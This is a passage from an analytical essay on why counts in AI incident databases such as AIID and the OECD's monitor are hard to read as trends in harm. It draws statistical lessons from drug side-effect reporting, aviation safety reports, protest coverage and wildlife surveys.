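**R₂ ÷ R₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁) × (p̄₂ ÷ p̄₁)**

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

**log growth in records = log growth in events + log growth in average recording probability**

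If p̄ is the same in both years, the last term is zero and records grow exactly as fast as events, whatever the level of p̄. This is an advantage over estimating a total, where it mattered a great deal whether the database captured 1% of minor incidents or 0.5%.

A small probability can easily change by a large factor. Records double whether p̄ rises from 40% to 80% or from 1% to 2%. The press would have to cover AI very differently for p̄ to reach 80%, but one submitter with a few keyword alerts might be enough to raise it from 1% to 2%. Trends are therefore easiest to distort for the harms that databases capture least completely.

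### When the mix of incidents changes

Even if the recording probability of every type of incident stays constant, p̄ can change, because it also depends on how common each type is:

**p̄ = Σ sₖpₖ**

Here sₖ is the share of events of type k, and pₖ is the recording probability for that type. Suppose the database keeps capturing 50% of serious incidents and 1% of minor ones.

| | Serious events | Minor events | All events | Serious records | Minor records | All records | p̄ |
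|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 2.2% |
| Year 2 | 50 | 8,000 | 8,050 | 25 | 80 | 105 | 1.3% |
| Change | −50% | +100% | +96% | −50% | +100% | +17% | −41% |

Events nearly double while records rise by only 17%, because most of the new events are of a kind that is rarely recorded. Records and events can even move in opposite directions. If there had instead been 200 serious incidents and 2,000 minor ones in year 2, records would have risen by a third, from 90 to 120, while events fell by 46%.

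Analysts can deal with this by looking at each type separately. In the table, serious records halve and minor records double, just as the events do. As long as each type's recording probability is constant, the growth rate of all events lies between the growth rates of the individual types, here −50% and +100%.

Narrowing that range requires only a rough idea of how much more likely serious incidents are than minor ones to enter the database. The true ratio is 50 to 1, which gives growth of 96%. An analyst who assumed 10 to 1 would estimate 83%, and one who assumed 100 to 1 would estimate 98%. All three figures are much closer to the truth than the 17% in the raw count. Rough weights work well in this example because minor incidents make up most of the weighted total at any of these ratios.

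Choosing the types is difficult. "Minor incidents" might include both wrongly refused benefits and fake celebrity photographs, which have very different chances of press coverage. A shift from one to the other would distort the trend again. Finer categories reduce this risk but leave fewer records in each. If the 362 incidents in AIID for 2025 were spread evenly over 30 types, each type would have about 12, and chance alone would typically change that number by three or four.

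### Changes in how databases collect incidents

In November 2024, the OECD changed how AIM identifies incidents, from what it calls traditional machine learning techniques to large language models. A chart that spans that month compares the output of two different classifiers. To make the series consistent, the OECD is applying the new method to earlier incidents.

Whether this works depends on which old stories the OECD re-examines. It describes re-annotating incidents and hazards it had already collected. If it doesn't also return to the stories the old classifier rejected, it will remove irrelevant entries without recovering the incidents it missed. Suppose the press covers 100 genuine incidents every month. The old classifier accepted 60 of them along with 20 irrelevant stories, and the new one accepts 90 and nothing irrelevant. Without re-annotation, monthly entries would rise from 80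 to 90 when the classifier changed, an increase of 12.5%. Removing the irrelevant entries would make the rise 50%, from 60 to 90, although the number of incidents had not changed. The OECD could measure the size of this break by running both classifiers on the same few months of news.

The number of duplicates can also change over time. Because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) stops adding articles to an event after four days, a lawsuit over an old incident can easily create a new record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that lawsuits involving generative and frontier AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so AIM may now hold more records per incident than it used to. Duplicates also arise within a single day. For example, two AIM entries dated 1 December 2026 seem to cover the same AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks, but one of them combines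 it with an attack on a simulated network in the United Kingdom.

AIID depends on people, whose effort varies. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, note that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, and attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. A low starting point exaggerates the growth that follows. The magazine TIME put the year-over-year rise in AIID's incidents at 50% from 2022 to 2024, which compounds to a factor of 2.25. If AIID captured 20% fewer of 2022's incidents than it normally would have, the factor without the dip would be 1.8, or about 34% a year. (Later submissions may have filled part of the gap.)

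Editors can also make recorded incidents rise by searching harder. In a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor describes running concentrated searches of news sources and fact-checking services in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. These searches make the database more complete but its trend harder to interpret. If recent articles are easier to find than old ones, the searches will add more incidents to recent years, and incidents in the region will appear to be increasing.

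### Reporting delays and changing press interest

Reporting delays have the opposite effect, because recent incidents have had less time to reach the database. When Stanford HAI compared AIID's totals for 2024 and 2025, incidents from 2025 had had a year less to be added, so the rise may turn out to be larger than 55%.

Abraham and colleagues correct for this by dividing each recent count by the fraction of incidents that normally arrive in the time that has passed. If AIID has 12 incidents from last month, and 20% of a month's incidents normally arrive that quickly, the corrected count is 60. For deepfakes since 2021, they found a median delay of one day, and 97.7% of incidents arrived within four months. Delays for driverless cars are much more uneven. The fitted model implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the 170-day average.

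This correction is sensible, but it assumes that delays are stable. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to arrive, so the pattern has clearly changed at least once. If editors became faster and 40% of incidents now arrived within the month, the corrected count in the example should be 30 instead of 60. Abraham and colleagues recommend developing models that allow delays to change over time. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many incidents will eventually enter the database, since an incident that nobody submits has no delay to measure.

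Press interest is harder to correct for because it can raise or lower the count, and because reporters move from one subject to another. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian found that robot accidents formed a prominent cluster of AIID's reports between 2015 and 2018, and that coverage then fell considerably. They interpret the fall as a shift in journalistic focus. That is plausible, but robots may also have caused fewer accidents, and we can't tell which from AIID's reports.

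Attention can rise even as the danger falls. Abraham and colleagues found slightly more driverless-car records in the six months after the company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, even though Cruise's collisions dropped to nearly zero in that period. They attribute the rise to heavy coverage of the suspension, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

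One proposed remedy is to divide incidents by the total amount of AI news. If newspapers write twice as much about AI and find twice as many incidents as a result, the share stays the same. The OECD said on AIM's front page in December 2026 that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

This need not mean that AI is causing less harm. Suppose that AIM processes 30,000 AI news events in a month, roughly its current volume, and identifies 300 incidents, or 1%. A year later it processes 60,000 and identifies 450, or 0.75%. The share has fallen by a quarter in either of these situations:

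- The additional news is about share prices and product launches, and reporters are no likelier than before to discover a given incident. The number of incidents has risen by 50%.
- Reporters are now twice as likely to discover a given incident. The number of incidents has fallen by 25%.

Dividing by AI news gives the correct trend in events only if the recording probability grows in proportion to AI news. There is little reason to expect this, because a newspaper can hire a reporter to cover AI companies' finances without assigning anyone to investigate their products.

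Some readers may instead take the share as a measure of harm per use, on the theory that AI news grows as AI spreads. Writing out the terms shows what this would require:

**share = (exposure × harm rate × recording probability) ÷ AI news**

The share follows the harm rate only if AI news grows in proportion to the product of exposure and recording probability. For example, if use triples and the recording probability doubles, AI news has to grow sixfold. If AI news only triples, the share will double even though each use is as safe as before.

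The numerator is also a problem, because AIM's chart can include hazards as well as incidents. Hazards dated 1 December 2026 include a rating agency's stress test of how AI might affect companies' credit, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch an AI data centre into orbit. A rise in the number of gloomy forecasts could therefore increase the share without any additional harm, unless the analyst filters out hazards.

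The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses shares. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, and describes patterns of increasing, intermittent and declining "proportional media coverage", which is appropriately careful wording. Shares add up to 100%, so rapid growth in one theme lowers the shares of the others. If health accounted for 10 of 100 entries one year and 15 of 300 the next, its share would halve while its entries rose by 50%. A theme described as declining may therefore still be growing, but more slowly than deepfakes.

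### When incidents cause the attention

Abraham and colleagues use Google searches instead of news volume. Their model predicts the number of deepfake incidents each month, μ, from search interest, the availability of deepfake tools and the passage of time, t:

**log μ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × (search interest) + log(exposure)**

They then compare the observed number with the predicted one and treat the difference as a sign of whether the risk was unusually high or low.

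But incidents themselves can drive searches. Abraham and colleagues mention the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024 as a single case that could raise worldwide attention by an order of magnitude. Two explanations fit the three months of invented data below equally well.

| Month | Search interest | Records | Explanation A: more incidents | Explanation B: better recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
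| 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 incidents, p̄ = 50% | 30 incidents, p̄ = 17% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 incidents, p̄ = 50% | 30 incidents, p̄ = 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 30 incidents, p̄ = 50% | 30 incidents, p̄ = 50% |

In both cases, the number of records is exactly a quarter of search interest, so adjusting for searches removes the whole rise and leaves a flat line. Under explanation B, the flat line is correct, because people became curious about deepfakes for reasons unrelated to the number of incidents, and their curiosity led to more incidents being reported. Under explanation A, people searched for deepfakes because they were hearing about so many incidents, so the adjustment removes a real tripling of harm.

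Influence probably runs in both directions, so the adjustment would remove some publicity and some genuine growth in unknown proportions. The estimate is also imprecise. Abraham and colleagues found that a rise of about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale was associated with 88% more incidents, but their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. Even a more precise estimate would not show whether publicity raised the incident count or the reverse.

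The model's prediction also includes a curve for the passage of time, so subtracting the prediction removes much of any smooth long-term rise. The remainder is better suited to detecting sudden departures from the trend than to measuring the trend itself.

The trend also depends on how exposure is measured. Between February and September 2025, AIID recorded about 13 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period that the researchers identified. Yet their adjusted measure of risk returned almost to its long-run average because their index of available tools had also grown. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had merely grown faster than the number of incidents.

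Analysts could do better by finding changes in attention that are unrelated to how often AI causes harm. When an earthquake or a World Cup fills the news, reporters have less space for technology. If fewer of the incidents from those weeks ever enter the database, the shortfall indicates how much attention affects recording. An election would be a poor choice, because campaigns produce deepfakes. But this method would measure the effect of a brief distraction, which may differ from the effect of several years of growing interest.

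### The insurers' ratio of incidents to usage

Insurers care about harm per use, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by a group from insurance, academia and AI companies, tries to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: lawsuits, AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, OpenAI's safety disclosures, and Anthropic's safety disclosures. Its usage index averages the number of Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which gets double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

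By 2025, the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per use. They recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time. It fell in 44 of 45 versions, and they attribute the exception mostly to missing data for 2023. When they left out only one series, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

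This is good evidence that no single series produces the result, but leaving out series can't detect a bias that several of them share. AIID's incidents and lawsuits both depend on someone making a harm public. If people increasingly treat AI errors as routine and don't publicize them, both series will grow too slowly, and the ratio will fall even if reliability doesn't improve. The researchers think AIID's underreporting may be growing.

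The company disclosures count banned accounts and removed content, so they partly reflect how hard a company looks for misuse. They also include harms that the company prevented. If OpenAI and Anthropic now look harder than they did in 2023, the incident index overstates growth, and the true improvement is larger than the ratio shows.

Usage is also hard to measure. Reasoning models process far more text than older models to answer the same question, so the usage index rises even if people ask no more questions. When the researchers compared AIID's incidents with company spending alone, the ratio fell by 91%, because incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold.

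Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of about 56% a year in the combined index. Better detection at OpenAI may explain some of this gap, but so may the mismatch between the sources of incidents and usage in the combined index. The researchers call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, which seems right for three annual data points.

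### How much could recording have changed?

None of these adjustments can establish that the average recording probability stayed constant. But an analyst can assume that it changed by no more than a certain amount and work out what follows. Rearranging the earlier equation gives:

**N₂ ÷ N₁ = (R₂ ÷ R₁) ÷ (p̄₂ ÷ p̄₁)**

Suppose records rise 1.6-fold. If p̄ could have halved or doubled, events changed by a factor between 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 and 1.6 ÷ 0.5 = 3.2, so they might have fallen by a fifth or more than tripled.

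| p̄ changed by a factor of | Events changed by a factor of | Did events rise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 1.28 to 2 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Unknown |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.4 to 6.4 | Unknown |

This approach is called partial identification, and the Manski bounds on the share of serious incidents are another example of it. The analyst makes only the assumptions that seem defensible and reports every answer consistent with them and the data. A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but the range in the third row would still run from 0.8 to 3.2 with a million records, because the uncertainty is about how incidents become records. The middle of the range is no more likely than the ends unless the analyst has some further reason to think so.

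Mengesha and colleagues also attach probabilities to their estimates. For each quantity, they choose an uncertainty factor u and assume a 95% chance that the truth lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. For chatbots and self-harm, they set u at 2 for the harm in each year. They draw the errors for the two years independently. This gives up the cancellation they argue for, because a bias common to both years would push both estimates the same way. The resulting uncertainty factor for growth is about 2.7, so the 95% range around their growth estimate of 1.7 runs from a fall of over a third to a more than fourfold rise. Assuming some shared error would narrow that range, but the analyst would have to justify how much of the error is shared.

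If a database already captures most incidents, better recording can explain only a limited rise in records. For example, if it already captured 79% of fatal robotaxi crashes, its coverage could have grown at most 1.27-fold, because coverage can't exceed 100%. A 1.6-fold rise in records would then mean that crashes rose by at least 26%, as long as duplicates did not increase. This limit doesn't help with unfair credit scores, because perhaps only 0.1% of them are recorded, so coverage could improve a thousandfold.

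The length of the series also matters, because if p̄ might have risen by up to 25% every year, it could have tripled in five years. A longer series still helps if records grow faster than p̄ could have. If records grow by 55% a year, events must have grown by at least 24% a year, and the rise would be clear after several years. But if p̄ might have risen by 60% every year, even a very long series couldn't show that events had risen. A single break, such as AIM's new classifier, is easier to handle because an analyst can start the series after it.

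Readers may disagree about how much recording could have changed, so it is often more useful to state the change that would reverse the conclusion. AIID's records rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the entries are genuine and separate, the number of incidents also rose unless the average recording probability increased by more than 55%. For the insurers' ratio, if the usage index is accurate, harm per use fell unless the proportion of harms that reached the incident index fell by more than about 80%, which would be a very large decline in two years. For the comparison within OpenAI, a decline of about 12% in the company's detection of misuse would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

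*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes a related measure for incident databases, called the E-value. It asks how strong a single unmeasured factor would have to be to explain an observed ratio RR entirely:

**E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]**

For a ratio of 1.55, this is about 2.5. Suppose the unmeasured factor is whether an incident happens in a place with a specialist technology reporter. For this factor to account for the whole rise in AIID's records, incidents in such places would have to be about 2.5 times as likely as others to enter the database, and their share of all incidents would have to be about 2.5 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Even then, the factor could explain the whole rise only if that share went from 40% to 100%, which is hard to believe.

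The E-value offers only limited reassurance, because it concerns one factor acting alone. Several modest changes can multiply to produce the same effect. If growing press interest raised the average recording probability by 20%, more active submitters raised it by another 15%, and wider searches by editors raised it by another 13%, the combined increase would be 56%, slightly more than the rise in AIID's records.

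## What have other fields learned from voluntary and press reports?

Nobody has measured how much the recording of AI incidents has changed, but several other fields have faced the same problem for decades. They rely on doctors to report side effects, pilots to report mistakes, newspapers to cover protests and volunteers to record wildlife. In most of these fields, researchers have been able to check at least some reports against a more complete count.

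### Drug side effects

Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, holds about 40 million of these reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects and determined how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects were missing from that system.

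If 94% of side effects go unreported, each report represents about 17 side effects. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies weights from about 6 to 50. A regulator who used a single weight for every drug and hospital could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Even serious side effects mostly went unreported. In five studies of general practice, 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of the serious ones. In five hospital studies, 95% of the serious ones went unreported. Analysts should therefore be careful about assuming that an AI incident database includes most serious cases, especially those that happen in private.

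The more complete count can also have gaps. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared hospital records with reports made to the UK's Yellow Card scheme for 20 types of drug reaction between 1996 and 2000. Depending on the type of reaction, the scheme had between zero and 130% as many cases as the hospitals, and up to 168% for fatal reactions. A figure above 100% means the hospital records missed cases, or some of the reports were wrong or duplicated.

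Publicity can quickly change the share of side effects that people report. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed.

| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| Five months before any coverage | 6 |
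| Three months with newspaper stories | 25.5 |
| Four months with television stories | 79 |

The switch had happened the year before, so wider use probably doesn't explain the 13-fold rise. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects are more likely to feel them, or to blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. If so, the coverage may have caused some real suffering as well as more reporting, and the reports don't show how much of the rise came from each.

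The rise was also temporary, and reports fell back to about their original level between the newspaper and television stories. A short burst like this affects an annual total less than a monthly chart, but a big enough one can dominate a whole year. In 2017, a new version of the thyroid drug Levothyrox, with different inactive ingredients, went on sale in France and received heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 side effects that year, 42% of all those collected in France. Researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation but did not find one.

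Publicity doesn't always have this effect. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) looked at 100 drugs with safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration. For 43 of them, they could also measure reports after a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half after 7 of the real alerts and 7 of the sham ones. A few drugs did show a clear jump in reports.

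This is useful evidence against assuming that every warning causes a surge in reports, but the sham dates are an imperfect comparison. They fall earlier in a drug's life, when its use may still be growing quickly, and regulators may issue alerts because reports have been rising. Either would make reports grow after the sham date even without an alert. For the specific side effects named in the alerts, reports rose by a median of 59% in the year after the sham date and fell by 5% in the year after the real one. They might have fallen further without the alert. A regulator's notice also reaches far fewer people than the evening news.

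### Comparing shares of reports

Drug-safety analysts mostly avoid estimating rates from these reports. They ask instead whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. The expected number of reports that name both the drug and the side effect is:

**expected = (reports naming the drug) × (reports naming the side effect) ÷ (all reports)**

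Suppose that liver injury accounts for 1% of reports about other drugs and 5% of reports about a new drug. The new drug then has well above the number of liver injury reports expected from the 1% share, which gives the analyst a signal to investigate. Comparing shares in this way cancels some kinds of reporting bias but not others.

| | Liver injury reports | All reports on the new drug | Share |
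|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Doctors report all its side effects twice as often | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| A news story doubles only the liver injury reports | 100 | 1,050 | 9.5% |

Extra interest in the drug as a whole would leave liver injury's share of its reports at 5%. Extra interest in liver injury with any drug would raise that share for every drug by about the same factor, so the new drug would stand out about as much as before. But extra interest in this drug's effect on the liver would raise the share for this drug, just as a growing danger would.

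*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report linking the vaccine to autism. In 1999 there were 42, when the formula predicted 0.4. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, and the attention it received caused the increase. Reports of autism after other vaccines then became disproportionate too, although none of these vaccines causes autism.

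Lawsuits can do the same. VigiBase has 886 reports of people losing the ability to feel pleasure after taking the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with an expected 101. But 95% of these reports list the same seven complaints, a combination that appears only six other times in the database, so they probably came from a single court case. Without them, there are 67 reports, compared with an expected 97.

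Many reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another. Statins are known to cause dangerous muscle breakdown, and 43% of VigiBase's reports of that condition involve them. This raises the number of such reports expected for every other drug. Venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010, but when Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, it stood out from 2003. In an AI database, thousands of deepfake scams could similarly make it harder to notice that one company's voice software appeared in scams unusually often.

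These comparisons are meant to show investigators where to look. The US regulator, the FDA, warns users of its reporting system that they cannot use the reports to estimate how often side effects occur. Its public dashboard, launched in March 2026, opens with a notice that the data alone cannot be used to "evaluate changes in event rates over time" (Fiscus 2026, *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). The FDA instead uses the reports to list possible dangers every quarter. It evaluates each one and may then change a drug's label, ask for more data or conclude that no action is needed (FDA, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*).

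Some researchers have found that disproportionality correlates with the relative risks measured in clinical trials. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) caution in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that these correlations tend to be inflated and vary greatly between drugs and reactions. They also cite an estimate that more than 66% of published analyses overstate their findings, for example by calculating a risk from reports alone.

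An analyst could use the same method to check whether self-harm is unusually common among one chatbot company's records, but AIID is small for this purpose. If a company had 50 of AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents, and 3% of all incidents involved self-harm, the expected number of self-harm cases for that company would be 1.5. Three or four cases might be a reason to read them closely, but could easily be due to chance.

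### Pilots' reports

Aviation has a more formal system of voluntary reporting. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1975 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report unsafe situations. NASA keeps their names confidential and cannot punish them, and reporting gives them some protection from penalties.

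That protection affects who reports. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and fears a fine has more reason to report than one who noticed a confusing runway sign. If the FAA enforced altitude rules more strictly, reports of altitude errors would probably rise even if pilots made no more of them.

The system also selects among the reports it receives. It passes reports of accidents to investigators elsewhere, and according to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. Suppose people send 10,000 reports one year and 12,000 the next, and staff enter 20% of them in the first year and 15% in the second. The database would gain 2,000 records and then 1,800, a fall of 10%, while the number of reports rose by 20%.

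Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, the reports cannot be used to estimate the frequency of such events or a stable trend. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) also concludes that voluntary reports are a non-probability sample and cannot provide statistically valid measures of safety. No one seems to have found a correction that changes this. After half a century, the system is valuable because it helps explain how things go wrong. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the system exists to find deficiencies in aviation and provide data for planning improvements, with a particular interest in human performance. One clear account of two pilots misreading the same chart can be enough to get the chart changed.

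NASA also tried to measure rates with a large survey that asked pilots how many safety-related events they had experienced. It tested the questionnaire with memory experiments and a field trial. The survey was meant to use a proper sample, which should have avoided the problem of relying on volunteers. But the National Academies panel that reviewed it found that pilots often seemed to round their answers, with too many numbers ending in 0 or 5, and had serious concerns about the accuracy of the data. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported the conclusion that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends. A survey asking people how often AI has harmed them could have similar problems, since respondents would have to remember the events and know that AI was involved.

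Aviation safety nevertheless has a reliable trend, because investigators count fatal accidents and airlines count flights. But fatal accidents are so rare that it can take years to see a change, so analysts have looked for an earlier warning in less serious events, such as collisions with birds. According to the National Research Council, no one has shown that any of these measures, or even changes in the rate of non-fatal accidents, can predict fatal accidents. People who treat a growing number of minor AI incidents as an early sign of disasters make a similar assumption with much poorer data.

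Many airlines also download flight recorder data from properly equipped planes. The recorders capture events whether or not a pilot reports them, but they can't show what the pilot intended, so the written reports remain useful. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar mixture for AI, with compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, some automated data collection, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

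### Protests, wars and terrorist attacks

Drug and aviation reports come mainly from people with direct knowledge of an event. Studies of protest and war often rely on newspapers, as AI incident databases do, and a few of these studies could compare the news with an independent record.

In *Images of Protest* (1996), the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith used permit and police records to list demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991. They then looked for each one in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the evening news of three television networks. The permits made a good benchmark because groups usually need a permit to demonstrate in Washington, and officials issue permits whether or not the press covers the event.

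The news covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. Large ones were much more likely to be covered, a kind of bias that weighting could correct. But coverage also depended strongly on whether the press was already interested in the subject. A modest march about nuclear weapons would be more likely to get coverage in a month when nuclear weapons were already in the news than a year later, when they weren't.

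Selection changed between 1982 and 1991, with television coverage depending more on what was already in the news. Weights calculated from the 1982 records could therefore have been wrong for 1991. This is a serious problem for any plan to measure the probability that an AI incident is recorded once and apply it to later years. The researchers could see the change only because they had permit records for both years.

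Nils Weidmann, a political scientist, studied a similar bias in Afghanistan. Several researchers had used databases of attacks drawn from the news to study whether mobile phones make violence more likely. But phones make it easier for reporters to learn about an attack. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann compared news-based records with the US military's log of incidents, and found that much of the apparent link between phone coverage and violence arose because attacks were more likely to be reported in places with coverage.

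Weidmann also proposed a check that works without a military log. Even without phones, reporters usually hear about attacks that kill many people. If phones caused violence, the link should appear among large attacks as well as small ones. The following example uses invented numbers for two equally violent districts.

| | Attacks that happened | Reported with phone coverage | Reported without it |
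|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Large | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 110 | 49 | 29 |

The district with phones appears 69% more violent, but the difference disappears when only large attacks are counted. Analysts could run a similar check on AI incidents by seeing whether a rise also appears among deaths in public, which the press has probably covered fairly completely throughout. If the rise appeared only among minor harms, better recording would be a likely explanation, although minor harms can also increase while deaths don't. The check also fails for severe harms that happen out of sight, as the hospital studies of side effects suggest.

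The Global Terrorism Database has a different problem, because different groups have collected its data over time. A private security firm, Pinkerton, recorded attacks from 1970 to 1997. Researchers at the University of Maryland later took over that archive, and other teams collected data for the following years, partly in retrospect, when old news had become harder to find. From late 2011, the university's own staff collected the data, using more automated searching. The codebook warns that differences in the number of attacks before and after the start of 1998, April 2008 and the start of 2012 may partly reflect these changes, and advises researchers to adjust for them.

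Researchers usually adjust for this by adding a sudden step to the statistical model at the date of each changeover. This works if the level of terrorism was otherwise changing smoothly, but terrorism itself can change suddenly at the same time. The last changeover came as the civil war in Syria was growing, and a model can't separate the war's effect on a jump in early 2012 from the effect of the new method. If both teams had recorded the same six months, researchers could have measured the difference between their counts directly.

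### Wildlife records

Ecologists have come closest to recovering a trend from volunteers' reports. Sightings alone cannot show how large a species' population is, but many volunteers return to the same places and record every species they see from a certain group, such as dragonflies. If a list includes eight dragonfly species but not the emperor dragonfly, that is evidence that the emperor was absent, or at least that the observer missed it.

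Repeat visits make it possible to separate these explanations. Let ψ be the share of ponds where the species lives, and p the chance that a visitor to one of those ponds records it. With two independent visits to each pond:

**share of ponds with a record on both visits = ψp²**

**share with a record on exactly one visit = 2ψp(1 − p)**

Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice in one year, and do so again ten years later with better binoculars. For each year, the analyst has two equations and two unknowns, and so can solve for both.

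| | Recorded on both visits | Recorded on one visit | Ponds with any record | Estimated p | Estimated ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 24 | 42 | 60% | 50% |
| Ten years later | 32 | 16 | 48 | 80% | 50% |

The number of ponds with a record rises by 14%, but the species lives in half of all the ponds in both years. In the first year, visitors often saw the species on one visit and missed it on the other, so they must also have missed it on both visits at some ponds. If the chance of recording it on each visit (p) is 60%, both visits would miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The 42 ponds with a record would then be 84% of the ponds where the species lives, which gives a total of 42 ÷ 0.84 = 50. Ecologists call this method an occupancy model. It uses the records themselves to estimate the equivalent of a recording probability, separately for each year.

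Volunteers' effort also varies from one visit to the next. Few of them write down how long they stayed, so ecologists often use the number of species on the list as a substitute. Someone who reports a single striking dragonfly was probably passing by, while someone who lists 15 species was probably searching. The model lets p rise with the length of the list:

**log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × log(number of species on the list)**

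The model adjusts for list length, so if volunteers become more thorough over the years and record longer lists, the extra sightings don't count as evidence that the species has spread.

Nick Isaac and colleagues tested several such methods in *Statistics for citizen science* (2014). They simulated volunteers who changed where they went, how hard they looked and how often they went out, then checked which methods found trends that weren't there and which missed real ones. Simple methods often gave biased trends or had little power to detect real ones. Occupancy models were among the best, along with a method called Frescalo, which estimates effort in an area from how many of its common species volunteers have recorded. No method worked well under every kind of change. The researchers recommended asking volunteers for a little information about their effort at the time, which would take little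 work and make the models more reliable.

Some evidence also comes from real records. Arco van Strien and colleagues applied occupancy models to casual sightings of butterflies and dragonflies in the Netherlands. The resulting trends were generally similar to those from the country's monitoring schemes, which use fixed routes and methods. This is probably the best example in any of these fields of a correction that worked, though the Netherlands is small and has unusually many keen observers.

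Boyd and colleagues, who weighted grid squares in their study of heather, doubt that such success is typical. An occupancy model corrects for species that people miss at the places they visit, but not for their choice of places. Suppose a dragonfly lives in 70% of ponds in nature reserves and 30% of other ponds, and that these shares never change. If half of the ponds volunteers visit in the first year are in reserves, the model will estimate that the dragonfly lives in 50% of all ponds. If 80% of the ponds they visit in a later year are in reserves, it will estimate 62%.

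Weighting by reserve status would correct the bias in this example, but it would not help if volunteers chose ponds for reasons nobody recorded, such as having heard that the species was there. In *We need to talk about nonprobability samples* (2023), Boyd, Gary Powney and Oliver Pescott use Meng's formula to argue that large numbers of records can make ecologists too confident in their conclusions about whole countries. They want researchers to assess the risk of bias openly before publishing a trend, even one estimated with a sophisticated model.

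### Which of these advantages do AI incident data have?

The corrections that worked relied on an independent benchmark, a measure of observers' effort, or repeated observation of the same places, and AI incident databases have a little of each.

Some AI harms leave official records. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian will normally appear in a police report, much as a demonstration appears in a permit file. No office keeps a similar file of unfair credit scores or chatbot conversations about suicide. A benchmark for one kind of harm is also of little use for the others, given how widely reporting varied between drug reactions. The Washington study suggests that researchers would need to repeat the comparison every few years.

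Effort is easier to measure, at least at the last stage. Since AIID usually names its submitters, an analyst could follow a fixed group of contributors. Suppose ten people submit 100 incidents in one year. The next year, those ten submit 95 and five new contributors submit 40. The total has risen by 35%, but the original group's count has fallen by 5%, which suggests that the new contributors explain most of the rise. The comparison is imperfect because a newcomer may submit an incident that one of the original ten would otherwise have found the next day.

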